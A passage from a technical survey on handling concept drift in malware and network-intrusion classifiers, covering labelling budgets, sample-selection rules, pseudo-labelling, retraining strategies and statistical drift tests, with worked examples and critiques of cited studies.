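We can use the strict cut-off from the start of this section to compare these methods when drift surges. Suppose 200 of each month's 10,000 samples are drifting, except in one month when an outbreak raises the number to 1,500. The table shows how many samples each method sends to experts, with the number of drifting samples that go unlabelled in brackets. A threshold found by search behaves like any other fixed cut-off here.

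| Method | Month before | Outbreak | Month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | 218 (80) | 985 (600) | 218 (80) |
| Fixed number, 218 a month | 218 (80) | 218 (at least 1,282) | 218 (80) |
| Rolling cut-off, target 218 a month | 218 (80) | 985 (600) | about 137 (about 124) |

In a burst of drift, as in the earlier example, a fixed cut-off gives the experts more samples than they can label, while a fixed number leaves drifting samples unlabelled. If the experts have time for only 218 samples, the fixed cut-off does no better than the fixed number. It does worse if they label samples in order of arrival, because they will label some less suspicious samples before more suspicious ones.

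The harm from leaving samples unlabelled depends on how varied the outbreak is. If all the new samples belong to one family, 218 labels are probably enough for the next model to learn it. If they belong to 40 families, the labels may cover only a few samples from each family and miss some families entirely.

The rolling cut-off also overloads the experts during the outbreak, because it relies on scores from the months before. It then rises too far, because the six-month window now contains 2,075 samples above the old cut-off and the target allows only 1,308. If the outbreak's scores are spread like those of the other samples above the old cut-off, as the last column of the table assumes, only about 63% of the samples that the experts would normally see still reach them. The cut-off stays too high for six months, until the outbreak leaves the window, and further new malware from the same authors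 is more likely to be missed during that time.

Retraining also makes the cut-off harder to set, because the window contains scores from earlier versions of the classifier. If the retrained version is generally more confident, fewer samples exceed the cut-off, even if the data hasn't changed.

### DriftXpert and the problem of rare drift

*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents DriftXpert, a network intrusion detector that illustrates how hard it is to flag rare drift precisely. It clusters flows by features its neural network has learned. It flags a new flow if the distance to its cluster's centre is more than α standard deviations above the average distance in the old data.

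Zha and colleagues choose the α that maximizes the ratio of the share of recent flows beyond the cut-off to the share of old flows beyond it. On traffic from a large company's network, this gave an α of about 3.5. In the cluster that had changed most, 18.7% of the recent flows and 0.9% of the old ones were beyond the cut-off, a ratio of about 20. If the distances had followed a normal distribution, only about 0.02% of the old flows would have been beyond it, so here too the false alarm rate is hard to infer from the constant.

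This method tends to favour strict cut-offs, whatever a miss costs. In the earlier example, the strict cut-off flags 2.2 times as many samples as it would in a month without drift, and the loose one only 1.3 times as many, so the ratio would favour the strict cut-off even if a miss cost 100 labels. Zha and colleagues recommend weighing the costs of false alarms and misses when setting a separate threshold, which decides when the batch as a whole has drifted. The same advice would make sense for α.

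They tested the flags on public data under local drift, where only some regions of the data change, and global drift, where entirely new attacks appear.

| Condition | Macro-recall | Macro-precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local drift | 84% | 50% | 81% |
| Global drift | 82% | 82% | 79% |

Macro-precision gives each class the same weight, however rare. The classes here are presumably "drifting" and "unchanged", so it averages the share of flags that were correct and the share of "unchanged" verdicts that were correct. When drift is rare, almost every "unchanged" verdict is correct, which alone brings the average to about 50%. A macro-precision of 50% therefore does not mean that half of the flags were correct.

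The three figures for local drift are consistent with a test in which the detector flagged about 1,900 of every 10,000 flows but only about 3 were drifting, so around one flag in 700 was correct. Zha and colleagues attribute the low precision to the small share of drifting samples. That does explain it, but an expert who worked through those flags would still find almost no drift. By the same reasoning, at least 64% of the flags under global drift were correct.

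In the company's network, DriftXpert flagged 1,357 of 42,875 flows from the second month, or 3.2%. Zha and colleagues conclude that experts need to label only these, which would reduce labelling by 97%. Even if every flag were false, the false alarm rate would be only about 3%, compared with about 19% in the local drift test. But Zha and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged flows had really changed, or how many changed flows the detector missed. In the cluster mentioned above, 0.9% of old flows were beyond the cut-off. If that rate held for all the traffic, about 390 flows would exceed the cut-off in a month without any drift, so nearly 30% of the flags would be false alarms. This estimate is only rough. That cluster alone had 1,926 recent flows beyond the cut-off, more than the 1,357 flagged in total, so the two counts must come from different samples of traffic.

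### Varying the number of labels with the amount of drift

Azizi and colleagues use their detector's flags to decide how many flows experts label each week, then choose the flows at random. This makes false alarms less harmful, because a detector that flags too many flows every week can still show that drift has increased since the week before.

They label at most 0.1% of each week's traffic, or about 33 of 33,000 flows. To set each week's labelling rate, they divide the share of flows that the detector flags by the highest share in any week so far, then multiply by 0.1%. If the detector flags 30%, 20%, 60% and 30% of the flows in four successive weeks, the rates are 0.1%, 0.067%, 0.1% and 0.05%. After each week, they retrain the classifier and the detector on all the labelled data.

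This rule never exceeds the experts' capacity, but one unusual week early on could reduce labelling for the rest of the deployment. In the example, the fourth week has as much drift as the first but gets half as many labels because of the peak in the third.

The table shows the average F1 over two years and 3.4 million flows, with every device type weighted equally. A similar classifier reached an F1 of 0.974 on data from the training period when all the traffic was labelled.

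| Number of labels | Choice of flows | Share labelled | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum every week | Random | 0.1% | 0.897 |
| Scaled to detected drift | Random | 0.083% | 0.893 |
| Scaled to the number of low-confidence predictions | Random | 0.087% | 0.894 |
| Random rate below the maximum | Random | 0.050% | 0.880 |
| Maximum every week | Lowest confidence | 0.1% | 0.885 |

Scaling the rate to detected drift saved about 17% of the labels and lowered F1 by 0.004, about as much as it varied between repeated runs. The saving was only roughly 590 labels over two years, or fewer than six a week, but it would matter more to an operator with a larger budget or more expensive labels. Counting predictions with confidence below 80% worked equally well, so an operator can get a similar saving without building a separate detector.

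The comparison with random rates doesn't show that the timing of the labels helped. The random-rate policy used 40% fewer labels than the drift-scaled one, which alone could explain its lower F1. Linear interpolation between the results for 0.05% and 0.1% gives an F1 of 0.891 at 0.083%, only 0.002 below the drift-scaled policy. A fairer test would have labelled a constant 0.083% every week.

The evidence for drawing the flows at random is stronger. At the same budget of 0.1%, labelling random flows gave an F1 of 0.897, and labelling the least confident ones gave 0.885. In an earlier experiment with no limit on labels, Azizi and colleagues labelled every flow that the detector flagged, which was 2.7% of the traffic, and reached an F1 of 0.917. When they instead labelled a random sample of each week's flows, the same share as the detector flagged, F1 rose to 0.965, but this policy labelled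 10% of the traffic.

The traffic of the Google Nest Mini, a smart speaker, changed at the end of July 2022, and the classifier's F1 for the device fell from 0.94 to 0.45 in a week. After retraining on the flagged flows, F1 was only 0.39 the next week. The detector had flagged flows from only part of the new traffic, so the classifier learned nothing about the rest. A random sample covered the new patterns much better.

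Random sampling works well here partly because the changes affect a large share of the traffic. A random 0.1% of 33,000 flows will include several examples of a change that affects a fifth of them. But if a new malware family makes up 5 of a month's 4,000 apps, a random sample of 200 will miss it completely more than three times out of four.

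## Choosing which samples to label and updating the model

An operator with a fixed budget still has to choose which samples the experts label and how to train on the new labels. The samples with the highest drift scores are more likely than randomly chosen ones to include a small new malware family, but they can be a poor training set.

### Why the top of the ranking can be a poor set

The system scores all the month's samples before experts label any of them. If a criminal group releases 150 repackaged copies of one new app, all 150 get about the same high score and use up three quarters of a budget of 200 labels. Retraining after the first ten or twenty labels would lower the scores of the other copies, but with monthly batches the model isn't retrained until all 200 labels are done.

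Outliers also waste labels. A distance score may rank a benign app built with an obscure game engine near the top, but if no later app resembles it, labeling it won't improve next month's predictions.

The selected set may also contain too few benign samples. For example, a new version of Android may add a permission that both benign and malicious apps start to request. If nearly all the labelled apps that request it are malicious, the classifier will learn to treat the permission as a sign of malware. A similar shortage may explain why, in Chen and colleagues' tests, an SVM wrongly flagged 12.9% of benign apps when CADE's score was used to choose 50 samples a month for labelling, but 0.6% when the SVM's least certain predictions were labelled instead. With 200 labels a month, the rate using CADE's score was also below 1%.

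Attackers can exploit any predictable selection rule. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who submits apps designed to get high scores, so that analysts label them and the system trains on them. Even if every label is correct, these apps can gradually move the decision boundary until the model misses other malware. No known active-learning method prevents this.

### Uncertainty, distance and diversity

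Uncertainty sampling selects the samples the model classifies with the lowest confidence. Common versions are based on the highest class probability, the gap between the two highest, or entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. With two classes, all three give the same ranking, because each depends only on how far the malware probability is from 0.5.

Chen and colleagues call uncertainty sampling a strong baseline for malware detection, partly because it favours labels that can change the model. An SVM's boundary depends only on the training samples near it or on the wrong side of it, so adding a correctly classified app far from the boundary doesn't move it. In a neural network, the correction from a label is roughly one minus the probability the network gave to that label. Confirming a prediction made at 0.55 therefore produces a correction of about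 0.45, compared with 0.01 for a prediction made at 0.99. Uncertainty sampling also needs no second model that could go out of date.

With 50 labels a month on the older Android apps, the SVM reached an F1 of 0.877 when samples were chosen by its own uncertainty and 0.876 when they were chosen by Transcendent's credibility. Chen and colleagues' improved version of CADE reached 0.864, and their own method, with the pseudo-loss score, did best at 0.892. Its lead was much larger on the newer apps, where it reached 0.799 and the SVM reached 0.634.

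Uncertainty sampling does not select apps that the model misclassifies with high confidence, which probably include the Mecor ransomware that the SVM got wrong. The true labels of these apps would correct the model the most.

Diversity sampling is meant to cover the whole month's data. One such rule, CoreSet, repeatedly adds the sample farthest from everything already chosen, so it avoids duplicates. But when it measures distance on raw features, it tends to pick outliers, because apps with many incidental features are far from everything.

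BADGE combines uncertainty with diversity. For each sample, it computes how training on the predicted label would change the model, as a list of numbers, and selects samples whose changes differ. Near-duplicates would cause almost the same change, so BADGE rarely selects two of them. Confident predictions would all cause changes close to zero, and therefore similar to one another, so it rarely selects more than one or two of those. Like uncertainty sampling, it misses confident mistakes.

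### Eight selection rules compared

Minnei and colleagues compared eight rules on Android and Windows data. The Android test had 75,000 apps for initial training, then 137,500 apps from January 2020 to June 2022 in quarterly batches, with nine benign apps for each malicious one. The Windows test had 1.5 million files from 2017 and 2018, about half of them malicious. The first month was for training, and the rest arrived in monthly batches. They labelled 1% to 10% of each batch and then retrained.

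The table shows average F1 for a random forest with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of benign samples. CLUE, another mixed rule, clusters samples and gives uncertain ones more weight.

| Selection rule | Android, 1% | Android, 2% | Android, 10% | Windows, 1% | Windows, 2% | Windows, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Random | 0.780 | 0.801 | 0.814 | 0.767 | 0.814 | 0.865 |
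| Lowest confidence | 0.785 | 0.800 | 0.837 | 0.690 | 0.714 | 0.896 |
| CoreSet | 0.760 | 0.756 | 0.818 | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.821 |
| CLUE | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.845 | 0.713 | 0.768 | 0.876 |
| BADGE | 0.801 | 0.831 | 0.844 | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.903 |
| Everything labelled | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.914 |

With 10% of the labels, most selection rules scored within about 0.03 of what labelling everything achieved, though random selection and CoreSet did worse. On the Android data, an SVM did slightly better with 10% of the labels chosen by BADGE (0.863) than with all of them (0.854). Minnei and colleagues conclude that active learning can cut labelling by up to 90%.

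The remaining 10% can still be a lot of work. It is about 460 apps a month on the Android data and averages about 6,250 files a month on the Windows data. Those Windows files would take 234 hours even if each got only a quick verdict of two and a quarter minutes.

At 1% and 2%, the choice of rule matters more, and retraining can make the classifier worse. On both datasets, the forest performed worse after retraining with CoreSet than with no retraining. On the Android data, random selection at 1% also brought no improvement, probably because a random 1% of a quarter's apps contains only about 14 malicious ones. Minnei and colleagues suggest that such a small batch may consist mostly of one class or contain outliers that distort the classifier.

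On the Windows data, random selection was far better than uncertainty sampling at 1% and 2%. The data changed abruptly between the two years, and a classifier trained on one month of 2017 probably misclassified many files with high confidence. A random sample includes some of those files. BADGE was the only rule in the table that beat random selection at every budget on both datasets, but its margin on the Windows data at 2% was only 0.005.

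The three versions of uncertainty sampling should select the same samples, apart from ties, yet their F1 on the Android data at 1% ranged from 0.763 to 0.785. A difference of 0.02 between two rules in the table could therefore be due to chance.

### Training on samples without expert labels

Experts never see most of a month's samples. Pseudo-labelling takes the ones the classifier predicts confidently and adds them to the training set, treating the predictions as true labels. Researchers call this procedure self-training.

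A classifier that is retrained on its own predictions can train on its own errors, a problem known as self-poisoning. Suppose it gives 60 apps from a new malware family a 0.97 probability of being benign, and the rule accepts every prediction above 0.95 as a label. The training set then gains 60 malicious apps labelled benign, and the retrained classifier will be even more confident that the next members of that family are benign.

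DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, runs five linear models together. When one of them no longer fits recent apps, the system updates it using labels the other models vote for. A separate team, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016 in *Is It Overkill?*. Its F1 was around 0.6 to 0.7 with its own labels and above 0.8 with true ones, and the gap appeared in the first month of testing.

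Minnei and colleagues found that simple pseudo-labelling was worse than no retraining. On the Windows data, F1 was 0.663 without retraining and between 0.546 and 0.609 with pseudo-labelling, depending on how many samples received pseudo-labels and whether malware had its own threshold.

Later methods try to choose predictions that are safer to use as labels. *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) treats the two classes differently because drift mostly makes detectors miss malware. Suppose a detector finds 260 of a month's 400 malicious apps and wrongly flags 18 of 3,600 benign ones. About 94% of its "malware" labels are right, including many with low confidence. Its "benign" labels are 96% right overall, but the 140 missed malicious apps are probably concentrated among the least confident ones. MORPH therefore draws predicted malware at random above a low confidence threshold, which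 lets in changed variants, and adds an equal number of the most confident benign predictions. However, those benign apps are the easiest to classify, so they provide little information about how legitimate software has changed.

Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, let the thresholds follow the data. Each class has a base threshold, and each month the system moves it towards the classifier's average confidence in that class:

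new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × base threshold

With λ = 0.5, a base of 0.8 and an average confidence of 0.7 for predicted malware, the threshold falls to 0.75. ADAPT also makes altered copies of samples by replacing some of their features with values from the same class. It trains on a copy only if the classifier's prediction still matches the label. Finally, it trains on blends of two samples and their labels, which makes the classifier less overconfident.

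The table gives the F1 for the model that worked best with ADAPT on each dataset. With ADAPT, the model used true labels only from the initial training period. The last column shows the same model retrained on true labels.

| Data | Never updated | ADAPT | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2013–2018 | 0.570 | 0.768 | 0.890 |
| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 0.449 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Windows files, 2020 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
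| Windows files, 2018 | 0.923 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| PDF files, six weeks | 0.980 | 0.991 | 0.988 |

ADAPT recovered more than half of the loss on both Android datasets, but its results were still about 0.12 below those with true labels. The other three datasets had little loss to recover.

These gains seem to contradict Minnei and colleagues' results. ADAPT's safeguards and the 200 random settings its designers tried before testing probably explain part of the difference. The type of drift also matters. In theory, self-training relies on data changing gradually, so that most confident predictions are still right at each step. Both teams used the Windows collection EMBER, but ADAPT's data covered only 2018, while Minnei and colleagues' data included the abrupt change between 2017 and 2018.

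A few expert labels make pseudo-labels safer. Minnei and colleagues first retrained the classifier on the expert-labelled samples, then used it to pseudo-label others. This helped when experts labelled 1% of the Android data or 2% of the Windows data, and the best results came from adding modest numbers of pseudo-labels. They reported only the pseudo-label settings that gave the highest F1 on the test data, which overstates the benefit of combining the two. When experts labelled more samples, the pseudo-labels added little.

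### CITADEL and SEED

*CITADEL* builds pseudo-labelling into the training of a neural network. It makes two altered copies of each unlabelled app, switching each yes-or-no feature with a probability of 1% in the first and 5% in the second. For an app with 1,159 features, that is about 12 and 58 changes. If the network's confidence in its prediction for the first copy is at least 0.95, *CITADEL* trains it to predict the same label for the second. If a malicious app has both a familiar feature and a new one, and the heavier alteration removes the familiar one, the network has to connect the new feature with malware.

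CITADEL chooses apps for experts to label by adding three scores, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1: how low the model's confidence is, how small the gap is between the two class probabilities, and how far the app is from the nearest labelled app. With two classes, the first two scores are identical after rescaling, so the total counts uncertainty twice and distance once.

On LAMDA, an Android collection with test apps from 2014 to 2025, CITADEL reached an F1 of 0.309 without updates and 0.709 with 50 labels a month. Chen and colleagues' method reached 0.374 with the same number of labels. The comparison on Chen and colleagues' own data from 2020 and 2021 is less clear. The CITADEL team reports 0.727 for its system and 0.695 for Chen and colleagues' method at 50 labels, but Chen and colleagues had reported 0.799. CITADEL's lead on that data may therefore come from how its team re-ran the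 older method. CITADEL also reduced the labeling work by using true labels for only 40% of its initial training data.

*SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the number of initial labels needed. Contrastive learning needs pairs of samples with known labels, and if only 20% of samples have labels, both labels are known in 4% of pairs. SEED instead matches each unlabelled sample with a similar labelled one and trains the network to represent the two alike. In later months, it sends experts the samples whose learned features differ most in direction from the earlier data, then matches the remaining samples with the newly labelled ones.

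The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the test months. On Windows files, Chen and colleagues' method scored 0.795 with all the initial labels and 0.613 with 20% of them, while SEED scored 0.810 with 20%. On Android apps from 2020 and 2021, Chen and colleagues' method scored 0.879 with all the labels and 0.780 with 20%, while SEED scored 0.855 with 20%. Across several monthly labelling budgets, SEED's average gain over their method with 20% of the labels was 40% on the Windows files and 14% on these apps. On older Android apps, the two methods were about equal with 20% of the labels. Contrastive learning seems to depend more on full labels where malware families do not form clear groups.

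### Learning to classify and reject together

The systems described so far use a classifier and a separate rule for selecting samples. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to do both, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The network classifies each app as benign or malware, or rejects it. Experts label the rejected apps, which then go into the next training set.

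A correct label earns a reward and a wrong one an equal penalty. Rewards for malicious apps are ten times larger because only a tenth of the apps are malicious. Rewards also grow with time, so an app from month 24 counts twelve times as much as one from month 2. For a malicious app in month 2, a right label earns 10 and a wrong one earns −10. Rejecting the app earns 1 if the network would have been wrong and −100 if it would have been right. Rejection also carries a small fixed penalty.

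Under these rewards, a network with accurate probabilities would never reject an app, because whenever its first choice is probably wrong, switching to the other label gives ten times the reward of rejecting. In practice DRMD does reject apps, probably because its learning is imperfect, and the number it rejects is hard to predict. With one setting of the fixed charge, it rejected about 7 apps a month on one combination of dataset and features and 947 on another. McFadden and colleagues then added uncertainty sampling to bring the number of training labels to a fixed budget.

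With 400 labels a month, this version reached an average F1 of 0.790 on apps from 2022 and 2023. The best ordinary classifier scored 0.674 in the direct comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the same classifiers reached 0.756 with 400 labels chosen by uncertainty, which would cut the gain to about 0.03. On apps from 2015 to 2018, DRMD scored 0.744 and the best ordinary classifier 0.817. Both results use Drebin's features. With a much smaller set of 379 features, DRMD was ahead on both datasets. McFadden and colleagues ran each setting once, so small differences are uncertain.

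### Training afresh or continuing from the old model

A cold start trains a new model from random weights on all the labelled data. A warm start continues training the previous model after adding the new labels. The difference matters because new labels are scarce. In Chen and colleagues' data, a training batch of 1,000 apps would contain only about seven of the 200 apps labelled in the first month.

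Nearly all the training in a cold start therefore goes to old apps. In a warm start, the network already classifies the old apps well, so they cause small corrections, while the new apps cause large ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that a warm start is better for neural networks in malware detection. With 200 labels a month chosen by uncertainty, a warm start raised a standard network's F1 from 0.870 to 0.885 on the older apps and from 0.685 to 0.700 on the newer ones.

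The warm start had the higher F1 in 11 of 16 comparisons across two selection rules, four budgets and two datasets. In its worst case, with 400 labels selected by CADE's score on the newer apps, it scored 0.680 and the cold start scored 0.779. An operator should test both on past data, in the order it arrived. Chen and colleagues chose their training settings this way, simulating six months of updates, because the settings that work best on data from the training period may adapt badly to later data.

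*Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* argues that neither option is best with very few new samples, because both let the model keep relying on patterns that have disappeared. For example, packed malware may consist mostly of instructions that reserve storage, and a network that has learned to associate these with malware will miss later malware that has fewer of them.

The proposed remedy is adversarial domain adaptation, which trains three networks together. The first turns each program's control flow graph, a map of its blocks of instructions and the jumps between them, into a list of features. The second predicts the program's label from these features, and the third predicts whether the program is old or new. Training adjusts the first network to make the second more accurate and the third less accurate, so its features are useful for classification and look the same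 in old and new malware.

The researchers trained on malware reported between March and May 2024, updated the model with a small set of labels from July, and tested it on August's samples. They then repeated the update with August labels and tested on September's samples. On average, the method matched ordinary supervised training with five times as many labels. In a test on changed forms of known families, ten new samples per family were enough to improve on earlier methods by 9% to 14%. The trial was short, with only two test months, and the method should help least with a new family that has little in common with old malware.

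### Weighting and replaying old data

Operators can also give new labels more weight. Miller and colleagues gave extra weight to files that a reviewer had cleared, and DRMD's rewards favour recent apps. Dropping old data has a similar effect. When McFadden and colleagues retrained DRMD only on a sliding window of recent samples, its F1 on one dataset with the small feature set rose from 0.523 to 0.674. The number of apps it rejected and trained on also rose, from about 345 to 947 a month, so the window alone may not explain the gain.

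Dropping too much old data risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. That earlier knowledge can still matter because malware families often return and reuse old code. Systems that cannot store or retrain on everything keep a replay buffer, a small set of old samples that they mix into each update. An operator with a few hundred new labels a month can keep everything, as Minnei and colleagues did. A replay buffer makes more sense for a company that receives hundreds of thousands of files a day.

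Replay also repeats any wrong label in the buffer at every update. SEED therefore waits a fixed time before adding a newly labelled sample, so that its label can settle. The delay suits labels based on antivirus votes, which often change in the first months.

### Refreshing the features and the drift detector

New apps contain features, such as web addresses and function names, that did not exist when the operator chose the classifier's inputs. *Is It Overkill?* tests whether updating those inputs helps. Using Android apps from 2015 to 2021, it retrains a network every month on the previous three months of apps, all of them labelled. One version always uses the 20,000 features selected at the start of 2015, and the other selects 20,000 again each month.

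Models that kept their original features and models with updated features performed almost identically for seven years, although the number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still appeared in any recent app, but those were enough to match the updated features. The result was the same on Windows files and with only a quarter of the training data. Updating the features helped in one case, when DroidEvolver trained on its own unreliable labels.

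So a classifier mainly needs to relearn how the existing features relate to malware. Minnei and colleagues' results fit this. They counted the features whose link to malware or to benign software stayed the same from the training data to the next batch, and subtracted the number whose link changed. Detectors with a higher result tended to have a higher F1 (the correlation was 0.58 on the Android data and 0.72 on the Windows data). Keeping the feature list fixed also makes a warm start simple, because the network's inputs keep their meaning.

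The drift detector needs updating too, as CADE's decline on later apps suggested. Retraining CADE's encoder on new labels changes every sample's encoding, so the operator has to recompute each class's centre and spread before using the 3.5 cut-off again. Conformal p-values need new calibration scores from the updated classifier. With the pseudo-loss score, much of this updating is automatic because the score and the classifier use the same network.

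A full update can take time, and a new family may spread quickly. Guldemir and colleagues combine a quick response to new samples with a slower update of the model. A system that assigns samples to the nearest class centre can respond quickly without retraining the encoder. Once experts have labelled a few members of a new family, the operator can average those members' codes and add the result as a new centre.

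## Testing whether a whole batch of data has drifted

Drift scores rank individual samples, but an operator may also want to know whether a month's data as a whole still resembles the training data. A batch test compares the new samples with a reference set, usually a sample of the training data. Most batch tests need no labels, so running one every day costs almost nothing. Many of them produce a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same source. The usual rule is to raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05.

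### Four ways to compare a batch with reference data

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares reference and new samples on one numerical feature at a time. For every value of the feature, it computes the share of each group at or below that value. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of the reference apps and 45% of the new ones request ten permissions or fewer, and no other value gives a wider gap, the statistic is 0.15. With 1,000 apps in each group, the limit at the 5% level is about 0.06, so this gap counts as drift. With 100 in each group, the limit is about 0.19, so it does not.

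The population stability index (PSI) divides a feature into bins and compares each bin's share of samples in the reference set with its share in the new batch. If these shares are p and q, the bin contributes (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q), and the PSI is the sum over all bins.

| Permissions requested | Reference share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| 6 to 15 | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
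| More than 15 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Total | | | 0.041 |

In industry, a PSI below 0.10 usually means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and above 0.25 a significant one. Ba (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these cut-offs have no statistical basis, because the PSI produced by chance depends on the number of bins and samples. With n reference samples and m new ones, the operator can instead multiply the PSI by nm ÷ (n + m) and compare the result with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of bins minus one. For three bins, the 5% significance threshold is 5.99.

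With 1,000 apps in each set, the example gives 500 × 0.041 = 20.6, and chance would produce a value at least that large about once in 30,000 tests. With 100 apps in each set it gives 2.1, and chance would produce a value at least that large in 36% of tests. Under the conventional rule, both results count as "little change". With only 50 apps in each set, the rule also gives false alarms, since two sets from the same source would have a PSI above 0.10 in 29% of tests.

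Tests of single features can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of all apps read contacts and half send text messages. If these were always different apps last year and are always the same apps now, neither feature's share has changed. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole samples instead. It uses a similarity measure that is 1 for identical samples and close to 0 for very different ones:

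MMD² = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the operator pools the two sets, repeatedly splits the pool at random, and calculates the fraction of splits that give an MMD at least as large as that of the original two sets.

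Another option is adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell old samples from new ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a procedure in which the operator mixes equal numbers of old and new samples, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the accuracy should be about 50%, and the classifier would get 116 or more of 200 held-out samples right only about 1.4% of the time.

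*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such tests on image collections altered in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing part of one class. The table shows the share of shifts that each test detected.

| Test | 100 new samples | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's softmax outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw features | 36% | 54% | 72% |
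| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier for old against new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best test runs one KS test on each class probability that the deployed classifier already computes, so it needs no second model. But when 10% of the images had changed, it detected 25% of the shifts with 100 samples and 54% with 1,000. A new malware family that makes up 5 of a month's 4,000 apps is about 0.1% of the batch, so only a method that scores each sample separately has a realistic chance of finding it.

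### Watching a stream and its error rate

Stream detectors update after every sample instead of waiting for a batch. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the classifier's error rate, so it needs the true label of each sample. If the error rate over i samples is p, its standard error is s = √(p(1 − p) ÷ i). DDM stores the p and s from when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard errors, and signals drift when it exceeds the stored p by three. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), DDM starts building a new classifier at the warning level, while the old one keeps making predictions.

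Suppose a classifier has made 50 errors on its first 1,000 samples, so p is 0.05 and s is 0.007. DDM will signal drift when p + s reaches about 0.071. If the true error rate doubles to 10%, p rises slowly because it still includes the first 1,000 samples, and DDM signals drift only after about 390 more labels.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) avoids this delay by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent values, such as 1 for each error and 0 for each correct prediction, and splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold that depends on their sizes and a chosen error probability, ADWIN drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the data is stable and shrinks after a change. ADWIN can also monitor a value that needs no label, such as the classifier's confidence.

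Detectors that monitor the error rate are fast and accurate, but they need labels, and *Time to Retrain?* (2024) calls it unrealistic to label every sample in production. The error rate can also rise when the class ratio changes, even if the classifier is as accurate as before on each class. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) tested classifiers that correctly classify 90% of positive samples and 70% of negative ones. Such a classifier's error rate is 20% when half of the samples are positive and 28% when a tenth are. In their simulations, a change in the class ratio alone raised the chance of a DDM alarm by up to 70 percentage points. They avoided this by tracking each class's error rate separately and updating it only when a sample of that class arrived.

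### How false alarms accumulate

A drift test at the 5% significance level raises a false alarm on an average of one stable day in twenty. If an operator runs it daily, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 stable days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the operator tests 14 independent features every day, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given stable day is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, and there are 21 false alarms on average over the 30 days.

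The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 14 features, each test uses a level of 0.0036, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day at or below 5%. To cover all 420 tests in a month, the level must be 0.00012. Lower levels miss more drift. The table shows this effect for a change in one feature that an uncorrected test would detect on 80% of days, assuming a normally distributed test statistic.

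| Tests that the correction covers | Level of each test | Chance of detecting the change on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 14 (one day) | 0.0036 | 46% |
| 420 (30 days) | 0.00012 | 15% |

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Ba recommends for many features, misses fewer drifted features than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k ÷ 14, and flags every feature up to the last one that passes. If the smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.006, 0.010 and 0.030, the limits are 0.0036, 0.0071, 0.0107 and 0.0143, so the procedure flags three features and Bonferroni flags one. It also allows more false alarms. On average, it keeps the false share of the flagged features at or below 5%, which is a weaker guarantee than Bonferroni's 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm.

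Larger batches make up for some of the lost sensitivity. Without them, a test that raises no alarm is only weak evidence that the data has not drifted. Ba recommends calculating the test's chance of detecting the smallest change that matters, and drawing no conclusion from the absence of an alarm if that chance is below 80%.

No fixed correction works for monitoring that has no end date. Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if the operator keeps repeating it. ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm within one window, but not over the whole stream.

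Farran's own monitor works like a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The stake starts at 1, and if the claim is true, no betting strategy can make it grow on average. Raising an alarm when the stake reaches 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the deployment lasts. In Farran's simulations, the monitor detected drift about as often as the best standard detectors, but much later when only part of the input range had changed. It also needs the true outcome for every prediction.

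### Two studies of false alarms

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms using about 30,000 census records with 14 features. He simulated 30 days of monitoring five times for each setting. He drew the batches for days without drift at random from the reference data, and simulated drift on the other days by gradually raising the ages in the records by 5 to 20 years. The table covers four of his five detectors, and the detection figures are for about 200 records a day.

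| Detector | False alarm days in 30, with 50 records a day | With 100 | With 200 | Drift days detected, ages raised by 5 years | By 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI above 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
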